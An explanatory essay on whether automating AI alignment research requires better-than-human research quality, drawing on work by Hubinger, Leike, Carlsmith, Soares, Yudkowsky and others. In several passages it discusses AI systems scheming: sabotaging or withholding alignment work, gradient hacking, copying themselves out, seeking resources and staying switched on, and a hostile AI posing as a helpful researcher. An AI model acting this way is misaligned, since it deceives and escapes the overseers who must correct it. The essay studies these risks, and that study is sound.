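# Does speeding up AI alignment research require better-than-human research quality?

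## The proposal and what "better than human" can mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers worry that AI will become very capable before they finish this work, and some have proposed that AI should do part of it. A language model learns to predict how a text continues from a huge amount of human writing, including research papers. So one could give it the opening of an alignment paper that nobody has written yet and let it predict the rest.

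How much this would help depends on what the field lacks. If alignment is short of working hours, a machine that quickly produces a lot of research at the level of good human researchers would help a great deal, even if none of it were better than a person could write. If the field needs ideas that very few people can have, or that nobody can, more work of the usual standard may make little difference. But "more research" and "better than human" can each mean several things, and the two answers are hard to compare without separating those meanings.

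### Predictors and conditioning

The fullest account of the proposal comes from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor, meaning a model that forecasts the data the world will produce. They compare this data to camera footage. For a language model, the footage is what people write on the internet, minus whatever the developer's software fails to collect or filters out. To forecast it well, the model needs to represent what lies behind the text, such as who is writing, what that person knows and what has just happened to them. None of this appears directly in the data, so the model has to estimate it from the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in detail and the rest of the world only roughly.

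Conditioning means giving the predictor an observation, usually a prompt, so that it forecasts what would follow if the observation were real. To do this, the predictor must first infer what led to the observation. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is very probably in the ground today. Likewise, a predictor given the first page of a paper has to estimate what sort of author would have written it, and then what that author would write next.

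Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022. They gave it only a heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation opened with a statement that there is unfortunately no single solution, followed by generalities about defining a system's goals. This is quite a sound forecast, because a document with that title written today would almost certainly not contain a solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit research group). This time the model wrote a report introduction that promised a full solution and outlined how the report would proceed. The added words changed the presumed author and therefore the text, but did not necessarily improve it. The experimenters had a forecast of a document that *claims* to solve alignment, and they could not tell whether it was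 the best attempt the model could make.

A language model may no longer count as a predictor once developers train it beyond the initial training on text, as they had already done with GPT-3.5. This further training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that the resulting model often still behaves like a predictor given a particular prompt, but they leave the question open and say their safety analysis does not apply to models that don't behave this way.

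### Where the proposal came from

The idea took shape in online posts in 2022. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) responds to a question from Evan Hubinger, later the first author of the 2023 paper. Hubinger asked how, given a good predictor and a prompt describing a helpful agent called Alice, one could find out whether Alice is deceptive. The basic prompt begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher", and an interview follows. But that sentence could come from a helpful and brilliant researcher, a hostile AI playing along, or an overconfident person who happened to do well on the test questions.

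Jermyn also proposed a prompt describing a world in which people solve the alignment problem slowly. In this scenario, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, restricts powerful chips, and spends 2% of its GDP on alignment for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook with proofs, which others then check for a century. The prompt ends where the textbook should begin.

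In July of the same year, Jozdien (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, developed a strategy that the post credits to another pseudonymous writer, Janus. Its central observation is that a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not how good they are. If you ask it for a large number of paperclips, it predicts somebody buying a lot of them in a shop. The post suggests two uses. With a very powerful model, one might simulate a *superhuman* alignment researcher. With weaker models, one might settle for an accelerator that criticises proposals and expands rough ideas into full drafts.

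The proposal in the 2023 paper, which has Jermyn as its second author, falls in between. The basic idea is to predict the most useful outputs that *humans* would produce, because a predictor asked for more than humans would write may end up forecasting the output of a harmful AI. Since this approach doesn't rely on a superhuman researcher, it depends heavily on how much one can get out of human researchers.

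### Why the presumed author sets a limit

The tie between output and author follows from the definition of a predictor, and one can write it as a sum over the authors *a* who might have produced a text:

P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) × P(text | a, prompt)

The first factor is the probability that this author is the one writing, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this author, in the situation the prompt describes, would write this text. A better prompt shifts weight towards better authors and better working conditions, but it cannot make an author write what that author would never write. If no author with appreciable weight in the sum could produce a proof, the proof gets almost no probability, even if the model is able to find it. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point, that a model could be superhuman at some task and still never show it, because nobody in the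 world it forecasts would plausibly perform at that level.

Jermyn met the same limit while trying to rule out the overconfident Alice. One remedy was to add to the prompt that Alice has proved 132 mathematical theorems, with the proofs attached. That makes a merely confident Alice unlikely, but if people have already proved those theorems, the prompt cannot make her much more capable than the best humans. He therefore considered crediting her with solving 47 open problems and saying that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers had confirmed her solutions. This raises the limit, but the author it describes may no longer be human.

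The model's own ability sets a second limit. A model that predicts poorly will imitate a great mathematician poorly. A reader of Jozdien's post also replied that a "superhuman alignment researcher" is so far from anything in the training data that the model's text may no longer resemble the product of any mind, human or otherwise. This worry is weaker for familiar kinds of human authors, which is another reason to ask how far such authors could advance the field.

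### Four kinds of "more research"

Suppose the predictor works well. What could one ask it for more of?

One could ask for more researchers by running the predictor many times, with each run forecasting a different person or project. This adds researcher hours, which measure the amount of work in hours of one person's time, regardless of quality. One could also ask for faster researchers, who produce the same work in less calendar time. A 1998 draft *FAQ* on superintelligence describes the extreme case, a human-like mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so the outside world would seem a thousand times slower to it.

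Another kind of improvement is longer unbroken work, in which one person or team stays with a problem for years. This matters for tasks with a lot of serial time, meaning steps that must follow one another and that people cannot divide among themselves. Finally, one could ask for higher research quality, meaning better ideas and judgements from one researcher in the same number of hours.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and excels at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster at the tasks they can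 do. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers correspond fairly well to Bostrom's collective, speed and quality forms of superintelligence. Unbroken work is not on his list, so it is easy to overlook. A mind at ten times human speed provides it automatically, since ten years of continuous thought fit into one calendar year. Ten people working for one year also supply ten years of labour, but none of them has thought about the problem for longer than a year. The reading guide gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

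Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so they all have the same *indirect* reach. For instance, a large enough group of fast, ordinary researchers might design a better mind. In most fields, this would make the differences between the forms less important in the long run. It helps less with alignment, because people want alignment research to come before anyone builds a mind much better than ours.

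*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a *t*-AGI (AGI being artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*, and Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The notation is useful here because "better than human" means very little unless we specify which humans, how many of them, and how long they have.

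### Three thresholds for quality

The lowest threshold is the quality of a typical researcher's work. Exceeding it isn't superhuman in any interesting sense, since by definition many researchers already do. A predictor that only reaches this level still adds research hours, and one that reliably predicts what good researchers would do already exceeds it.

The next threshold is the best individual researcher in the field. To pass it, a predictor would need to produce ideas or judgements that no single living researcher would reach in the same number of hours.

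The level that Hubinger and colleagues call "max human" is higher than both. It covers any task that any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in some reasonable period, for which they suggest five years. They hope that careful conditioning can safely get most of the way to this level. They describe their aim as "slightly superhuman" work, which is more modest than it may sound, because they mean single tasks and results that some conceivable group of people could have reached.

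Unlike the other two thresholds, the max-human level depends on how many people work on a problem and for how long. A project can be far beyond the best individual because it needs forty specialists for four years, even if none of them is exceptional. Five years is an arbitrary example of the time allowed, and Jermyn imagined a world where researchers had two thousand. People might still reach a result in fifty years that is beyond the max-human level for five. Showing that a problem is beyond a large project of ordinary length is therefore not enough to show that it needs better minds.

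### Hours-limited and insight-limited fields

A field is hours-limited if it would progress much faster with more work of a quality that humans already achieve. It is insight-limited if it needs ideas that more hours of ordinary work would not produce. In the weak form of insight-limitation, a few humans could have the missing ideas, while in the strong form no human could.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions are related. Let *p* be the chance that one day of a given researcher's work produces the missing idea, and suppose the days are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rare researcher with *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is about 22% over a working year of 250 days and about 92% over ten such years. For ordinary researchers with *p* at one in a hundred million, a thousand people working for a year have a combined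 chance of about 0.25%. If *p* is zero for everyone, the chance is zero however long they work.

The rare researcher's case is the weak form. Copies of the best living researcher would satisfy it, though people who say that alignment needs rare insight often sound as if they were asking for something better than human. A predictor that forecasts such a researcher's work many times over would still produce only what a human could write, and the only change is whose work one asks for. Only the strong form requires work beyond any human's.

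The calculation also shows that the border between an hours-limited field and a weakly insight-limited one depends on the supply of hours. With enough ordinary researchers, even a one-in-a-hundred-million event eventually happens. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent. Repeated forecasts of one person from similar prompts will tend to follow similar reasoning and miss the same things, so a thousand copies are worth less than the formula suggests.

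The copies must also be accurate, and a model can only learn about an individual from its data. Hubinger and colleagues use Hubinger, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, as an example. Given that he has left the Bay Area, a model with little data about him might predict that he went home to his family, while a model with detailed data might rate an earthquake as the more likely reason. A model that can be wrong about where someone is from can also be wrong about what makes their research unusual. So although the weak form doesn't require superhuman work, it does require the model to accurately predict the habits of thought that are rarest in its training data.

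### Three test cases

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that mimics one researcher on days when that person has slept well and is in a good mood. They mention it as a use for early, fairly weak models, in connection with a plan by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. They point out that a person's best and worst days differ a great deal, so a long string of someone's best days could be very productive for brainstorming, designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code.

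A string of a researcher's best days is better than the person's average work, but not better than the person can do, because the researcher might really have had any one of those days. If one day in ten is a best day, then 250 of them in a row are what the person would deliver over ten working years, with the other days removed. No human has ever produced such a string, yet it crosses none of the higher thresholds unless the researcher was already near them. It is close to ideal for an hours-limited field, and it helps a weakly insight-limited one if the researcher is one of the few.

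Asking for the work of a good team with five undisturbed years is a different sort of request. It falls within the max-human level by definition, since that level allows for the best possible group. The members may be no better than today's researchers, but their result could still go well beyond anything in print, because hardly any real team gets five years free of deadlines and other duties.

Such a team is also harder to obtain from a predictor than the string of good days, because the model has to forecast five years of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 future dates, it seemed to write as a person of the present would, and their best guess was that models of the time did not really forecast the future. Length is also a separate requirement from the number of runs, because five one-year runs can't simply replace one five-year run.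 If the runs happen in parallel, someone must first divide the problem into independent parts. If each run instead starts from the previous one's results, the predictor's input shows a year's research appearing overnight, and a powerful AI is one possible explanation for that.

The last case comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than that. He thought the weak kind could still be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have nearly two years to think during each of their minutes, and Vinge had little doubt that such a prisoner could talk its way out. But he thought the strong kind was profoundly different, and asked about a dog's mind running at very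 high speed, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..."

Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed is the clearest illustration of the strong insight limit. Speeding up a mind does not help with a task it cannot do at all. Vinge added in brackets that the result might be different if someone first cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed. In that case, the extra speed would be useful because the quality of the mind had already improved.

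The dog comparison is much weaker as evidence about human researchers. A dog's thousand years would leave no record to build on, whereas people write things down, invent notation and instruments, and teach one another. Ordinary human brains have thereby reached results that no one could have reached alone in a lifetime. The comparison bears on alignment only if the missing ideas are ones human minds could not form at all, however long they worked and however much they built on earlier work.

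## The argument that alignment lacks researcher hours

The best-known plans for automating alignment research do not count on ideas beyond human reach. They start from the view that there is too much work for the few people available, and perhaps too little time. One can set out the argument as four premises:

1. Researchers of the kind that already exists would solve the open problems of alignment if they had enough time.
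2. AI systems can supply work of that quality cheaply and fast.
3. They can do so before AI systems arrive that are too dangerous to use.
4. The work of each generation of AI systems is enough to align the next, slightly more capable one.

Advocates rely on these premises to different degrees. If premise 1 holds for all of alignment, including superintelligence, then premise 4 adds little, because enough human-quality work would solve the whole problem. Premise 4 matters most to people who doubt that human-quality work is enough. In their view, humans only need to align an AI researcher about as good as themselves, and its successors would solve the rest.

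### From a minimal viable product to Superalignment

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, or safe for every purpose, since alignment research doesn't require acting in the physical world. He thought the field lacked researcher hours because it had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn money into alignment progress. But he left open whether humans could ever solve the entire alignment problem, so he relied on premise 4 at least as much as on premise 1.

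A year later, OpenAI adopted the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and set a four-year deadline.

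Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and said that other research efforts would absorb its work, Quartz reported. A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power. The team got about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation in The New Yorker.

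The team never had the means to carry out its plan, so this case doesn't test the four premises. But it shows a condition they leave out. Automated research hours require computing power, which a company has to choose to devote to alignment.

Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company that now pursues the same idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that automated alignment post-training "could become practical in the near term". Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The company plans to study such automation on models close to those it sells.

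### How good the work has to be

"Human-level" can mean a typical researcher or the best one, and several advocates want something close to the best.

Paul Christiano (2022) takes the least demanding position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. Christiano expected AI systems to help by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, in small ways at first. A system can do this without matching even a typical researcher in every respect. He originally also wrote that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while they were still worse than people in many ways, because they would be fast and cheap. When a commenter called that a pretty high bar, Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong and retracted it. He still thought such systems could contribute a lot compared with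 humans.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike now aims for a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that its developers trust more than themselves. "Us" means the alignment researchers at a leading AI company, so the model would probably have to be much better than the typical researcher.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sets the highest standard. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP", but for an AI that can safely perform *all* the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Such work would help even a weakly insight-limited field, so Carlsmith's plan doesn't depend on ordinary researchers being good enough.

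He also considers the possibility that humans can build an alignment MVP but could not align a superintelligence directly. In a footnote he concedes that this makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than top humans, because one that is merely more efficient offers only a speed-up. The argument from researcher hours alone does not apply to this case, since if humans would fail however long they had, something along the way has to be better than they are.

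### Premise 1: existing kinds of researchers, given time

Christiano defended premise 1 by arguing that society had spent very little total effort on alignment. He thought Yudkowsky had judged the problem's difficulty largely from his own experience at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it) was therefore little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks the risk depends strongly on how much people try, and that it could fall to 7% with international coordination and large investments in safety. His estimate includes political measures, so it is only partly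 about research hours.

A neglected field looks much the same whether it needs more hours of work or a new idea. Christiano's argument removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that alignment lacks researcher hours, and he says that we mostly don't know how hard the problem is. He also grants that researchers elsewhere tend to pick problems just out of reach, while people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it is solvable.

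Carlsmith describes the case in which premise 1 fails outright because no amount of top-human-level research would be enough, even if the researchers first used it to build systems more capable than themselves. The persistent disagreement among alignment researchers is one reason to take this seriously. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano, although both were honest. If such disputes survived vastly more research, some of the people making the critical decisions could easily remain wrong. Carlsmith answers that the field is still young and immature, which is true, but we can't infer from this how it will mature.

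Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP mainly requires a lot more experimental work of the present kind. Experiments on existing models resemble ordinary science, where people have a good record of making progress. Work on overall safety strategies or the nature of agency is closer to philosophy, where disagreements last much longer. For the full path to superintelligence, he assumes that people or AI systems will also need conceptual advances that they cannot test right away. On this view, premise 1 is more plausible for reaching an alignment MVP than for the full path to superintelligence.

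If the claim that alignment lacks researcher hours is false, Carlsmith thinks people could either refrain from building superintelligence or look for better human researchers, for example through whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Automated research would still be useful because it could produce evidence that the danger is real.

### Premise 2: cheap and fast work of that quality

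In Daniel Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that recruiting AI scales much better than recruiting people, because all one has to do is buy more processors. He did not expect AI to replace researchers one at a time. It would take over one type of task after another, until it did 99% or 99.9% of them. If AI does a share *f* of the work and this costs people no time, each human hour supports this many times as much research as before:

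output per human hour = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating 90% of research work multiplies output by 10, automating 99% by 100, and automating 99.9% by 1,000, so the share left to humans matters a great deal. Suppose deciding what to study takes 5% of researchers' time and AI cannot do it. Output can then rise at most twentyfold, however fast AI does the rest. Even this assumes that the decisions take no longer when there are twenty times as many results to consider.

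Leike reported that by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts of model behaviour. It had also passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview. The gain was still modest by one rough measure. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies they thought the tools multiplied their teams' output by about 1.1 to 1.3.

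Models have improved a lot since then, and on well-defined tasks the speed-up can be much larger. For example, Anthropic offered people rewards for finding weaknesses in the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, then built an automated system to find them. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took one to two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. In alignment research itself, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents whose best methods outperformed the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

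Much alignment research lacks the clear test of success that these tasks have. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack such a test, and that automated alignment research is one of them. Filan had raised a related problem in 2023, that even a small assignment, such as looking at some results and suggesting what to do next, seems to require a view of the entire project. Leike answered that people could put the broader goals into the prompt and judge whether the suggested direction was better than their own ideas. This might be inefficient, but an automated researcher, unlike a commercial chatbot, doesn't have to compete in a market.

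In 2026 he added that models could try many things, most of them uninteresting, and people or models would then filter the findings and replicate the best. He also pointed out that decisions based on research taste take up a very small fraction of researchers' time. That is a good reply if the worry is about hours, but a weaker one if a few of those decisions determine whether the remaining work is worth doing.

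A reader of Leike's post raised a different objection. Human science is reliable because independent groups make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas copies of one model, or of closely related models, will tend to share their mistakes. So even if each piece of AI research is as good as a person's, the field as a whole may be less reliable.

### Premise 3: help before danger

Christiano thought AI systems would become useful for alignment before they became catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI to improve itself gradually, without a crucial threshold, by doing research and development much as people do, so a system that could double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky, as Christiano understood him, expected extremely fast self-improvement before AI made superhuman contributions to other fields such as alignment.

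Filan described to Leike a version of the difficulty that does not depend on sudden self-improvement. A good automated alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand very well how AI systems go wrong. A system with all these abilities already sounds dangerous, so its developers might have to solve the alignment problem before they could use its help. Leike replied that the order in which abilities appear is an empirical question. Developers can test a model's research ability separately from its ability to, say, lie coherently or copy itself to an outside computer. And a model given only small, self-contained tasks needs no long-term goals, since people can combine the results.

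Carlsmith gives another reason to expect a useful period. He argues that an AI capable of taking control from humans would probably also be capable of top-human-level alignment research, because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. But its developers might not get that research, because the AI might be scheming (covertly working against them) and sabotage the research or withhold its best work. The period could also be too short. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to attempt a large amount of alignment research while AI capabilities are exploding, so he wants developers to hold back capabilities as well as automate alignment research.

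Requiring higher research quality in premise 1 makes premise 3 harder to defend. The modest help that Christiano described can begin early, but an AI that equals top experts at every research task will probably arrive later, leaving less time before more dangerous systems arrive.

Leike argued that automation would benefit alignment research more than capabilities research, since far fewer people work on alignment. This is right if both sides receive the same *number* of automated researchers. For example, if 100 people worked on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, adding 10,000 automated researchers to each side would make them almost equal in size. If automation instead multiplies each side's output by ten, the ratio stays at ten to one. The outcome depends largely on how companies divide their computing power, and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is not an encouraging precedent.

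### Premise 4: each generation aligns the next

Leike expected the first human-level system to work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", rather than start with superintelligence. That iteration would then work on aligning the one after it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, spell out such a scheme in order to criticise it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

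In their version, many copies of a system called Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. The copies and the researchers then use all their evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, including on assessing Agent N+2. People do less of the research each time. The plan requires that the initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming, and the hope is that each step is small enough for Agent N to manage.

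Recent experience offers some support for this argument. Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one AI system try to provoke misbehaviour in another, while a third judges the result. Claude models improved a lot on this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to the training data accounted for much of the improvement. People who think the hard part is still ahead can accept this. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current models as pretty well aligned.

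The scheme keeps working only if Agent N and its human colleagues can do research good enough to align Agent N+1. If *q*(N) is the quality of their research and *d*(N+1) is the quality needed, then *q*(N) ≥ *d*(N+1) must hold at every step. Small steps help, because *d*(N+1) is then only slightly higher than *d*(N), but the scheme still eventually fails if *d* keeps growing faster than *q*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the researchers begin with twice the quality they need. If the quality they supply then grows by 10% per generation and the quality they need grows by 20%, the scheme succeeds for seven generations, with nothing that looks like a failure, and fails at the eighth.

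There are good reasons to think the required quality does rise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a more capable model has more ways to misbehave, so researchers must test for more things, and some of the new strategies may be harder to detect, such as gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. A more capable model's research is also more complex and harder to check. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer do this. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a 2026 essay, argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

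In reply, an advocate can say that *q* rises too, since each new agent is a better researcher than the last. Leike adds that the path from today's models to an automated researcher looks continuous, which lets developers adjust their safeguards along the way. If they fall behind, they may at least notice. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a known failure to find a way to align Agent N+1 from research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has caught. In the first case, a developer can choose not to deploy that agent.

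But this reply changes what the argument requires, because it begins with human-quality work and later relies on agents whose research is better than any human's. Leike expected a convincing solution for superintelligence to look quite different from present methods, perhaps with formal proofs or theoretical guarantees, and he left it to later systems with "even more brain power". Carlsmith also expects superintelligence to bring distinctive problems that would remain after aligning a top-human-level researcher.

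A predictor of human researchers fits badly into such a scheme. It can supply more hours at each step, but its *q* cannot exceed that of the researchers it predicts. If *d* exceeds that level, the operators have to stop or hand the research over to a different kind of system.

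## The argument that alignment lacks rare insight

Critics of automated alignment research don't deny that the field is small. Their complaint is that it spends most of its hours on the wrong problems, and they expect extra hours to go the same way. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, have developed this view furthest. Neither of them lays it out step by step, but it comes down to four premises:

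1. The central problems of alignment are not yet well posed, so a competent newcomer can't tell what to do next or whether an attempt has worked.
2. Posing them takes ideas outside the existing patterns of work.
3. Very few people, or none, produce such ideas.
4. More work of the present kind does not add up to them.

The third premise is the weak form of insight-limitation if it reads "very few" and the strong form if it reads "none". A predictor of human researchers could in principle be good enough if the weak form is true, so it matters a lot whether Soares and Yudkowsky hold the weak form or the strong one.

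### The problem that Soares thinks almost nobody works on

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asked whether each of about a dozen proposals deals with what he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet people invented birth control once they became generally capable.

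Soares isolates the problem by supposing that developers only want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple concept (carbon atoms in a particular lattice), and the AI doesn't have to accept correction. Training could make it good at producing diamond-like things in many environments, but he thinks people have basically no idea how to make it keep pursuing diamond after the sharp left turn. A plan to train truthful AIs has the same gap, and truthfulness is a harder concept than diamond because whether a statement misleads people depends on what is going on in their minds.

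Soares thinks most plans either assume this gap doesn't exist or try to get around it. He makes an exception for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who suspects that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that people could learn to find them even in an alien mind. Soares doubts this, but says that success would solve a big part of the problem. He also supports interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, though he thinks it would solve the hard part only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it easy to direct, and people understood it well enough to direct it.

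Soares wrote most of the other side's lines in these discussions himself and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals. His survey is therefore evidence of how he judges the field, and many people in the field would disagree with him. It still illustrates the fourth premise. If most working hours go to projects that would not matter even if they succeeded, ten times as many hours will mostly produce more such projects, but they will also produce ten times as much useful work. The premise therefore depends on the further claim that the amount of useful work is close to zero or, as Soares has argued elsewhere, that researchers' efforts on it don't simply add up.

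### How rare the insight has to be

Soares holds the weak form. He calls the problem "normally hard" and says that very little effort goes into it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, also from 2022, he says his pessimism does not come from extraordinary technical difficulty. He expected the theoretical work he found most relevant at MIRI to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. But he thought that if fifty people tried that sort of work instead of three to six, one might find the answer in time.

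In another remark, he gives the number of researchers an even larger role. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each aimed at the central problem, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted every one. For example, if each agenda had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. So more researchers would help if they attacked the right problem in different ways. Repeated forecasts of one researcher would not meet that condition.

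Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect catastrophe, but it opens by granting that human science could solve every problem on the list, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the textbook's ideas to be simple, and compares them to an advance in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, inside each layer. A much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works far better, but it took decades to be discovered and catch on. Yudkowsky thinks people won't have decades to solve alignment, and that the first serious failure of a dangerous system will kill everyone.

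In his prompt about the year 4000, Jermyn asks a predictor for nearly this textbook. By Yudkowsky's own account, an accurate forecast of it would be enough, and humans would have written every page. But they would have learned from a century of trials, including failed ones. A predictor can't run those trials, so it would have to predict their results. Simulated hours of thinking can replace the trials only as far as researchers can work out the results without running them.

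Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Soares about who could do the work. He thinks the field selects for people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also wouldn't expect great alignment work from geniuses hired from other fields at $5 million each, because they earned their reputations in fields where good results are easy to tell from bad ones. His test for a core alignment researcher is the ability to write a list like his from scratch and unprompted, and he knew of nobody else who had done it.

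Even this claim is about the people then working on alignment. Yudkowsky concedes that talented people in their twenties who have done their reading are more likely to contribute than someone picked at random. In the kind of world he thinks might survive, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which criticises plans like Superalignment. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of its online supplement, they note that people who tackle alignment directly tend to look for a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the work requires great skill, and that an AI with that skill would be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive.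 They add that people could not tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

This is still the weak form, since slow human progress is progress. Neither writer says that no human could have the missing ideas.

### An AI that acts exactly like Alice

If alignment lacks the insight of a few rare people, researchers could train an AI to imitate one of them. Soares discussed this possibility in late 2022 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed.

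They agreed that three properties together make an AI dangerous. It is powerful enough to disempower humanity. It pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and staying switched on, which help with almost any goal. And it does not reliably avoid acts that are obviously unintended and dangerous, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that rewarding AIs for creative results beyond human ability is likely to produce this combination. Such training encourages the subgoals and probably teaches the AI to avoid only the dangerous acts that an overseer would catch.

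Karnofsky therefore imagined a much gentler training run. It starts with a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained to predict text. The two men assumed that at some point in this training the model becomes able to replace today's top alignment researchers, well enough to solve alignment mostly on its own. A small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, then trains it to act exactly like one researcher, "Alice". The imitation has to hold up when the research reaches questions unlike anything in the training data. Nobody rewards the model for being more ambitious than Alice, and both agreed that a fully faithful imitation of her should be safe.

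Karnofsky made the setup unrealistic on purpose because he wanted a case near the safe end of the range. If such a run had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think developers using more realistic methods might simply get lucky. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think they needed a big advance in interpretability, training methods or something else.

The research also had to be "needle-moving", meaning work with many new insights that can challenge and go beyond existing paradigms. Suppose Anthropic's researchers had analysed ten neurons in a network. A shallow imitator could analyse a thousand more in the same way, but the needle-moving part comes afterwards, when Alice has these observations and no plan for using them. She then has to ask what she is trying to achieve and why, what stands in her way, and whether to redesign the whole approach. She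 doesn't need to be better than a human researcher to do any of this.

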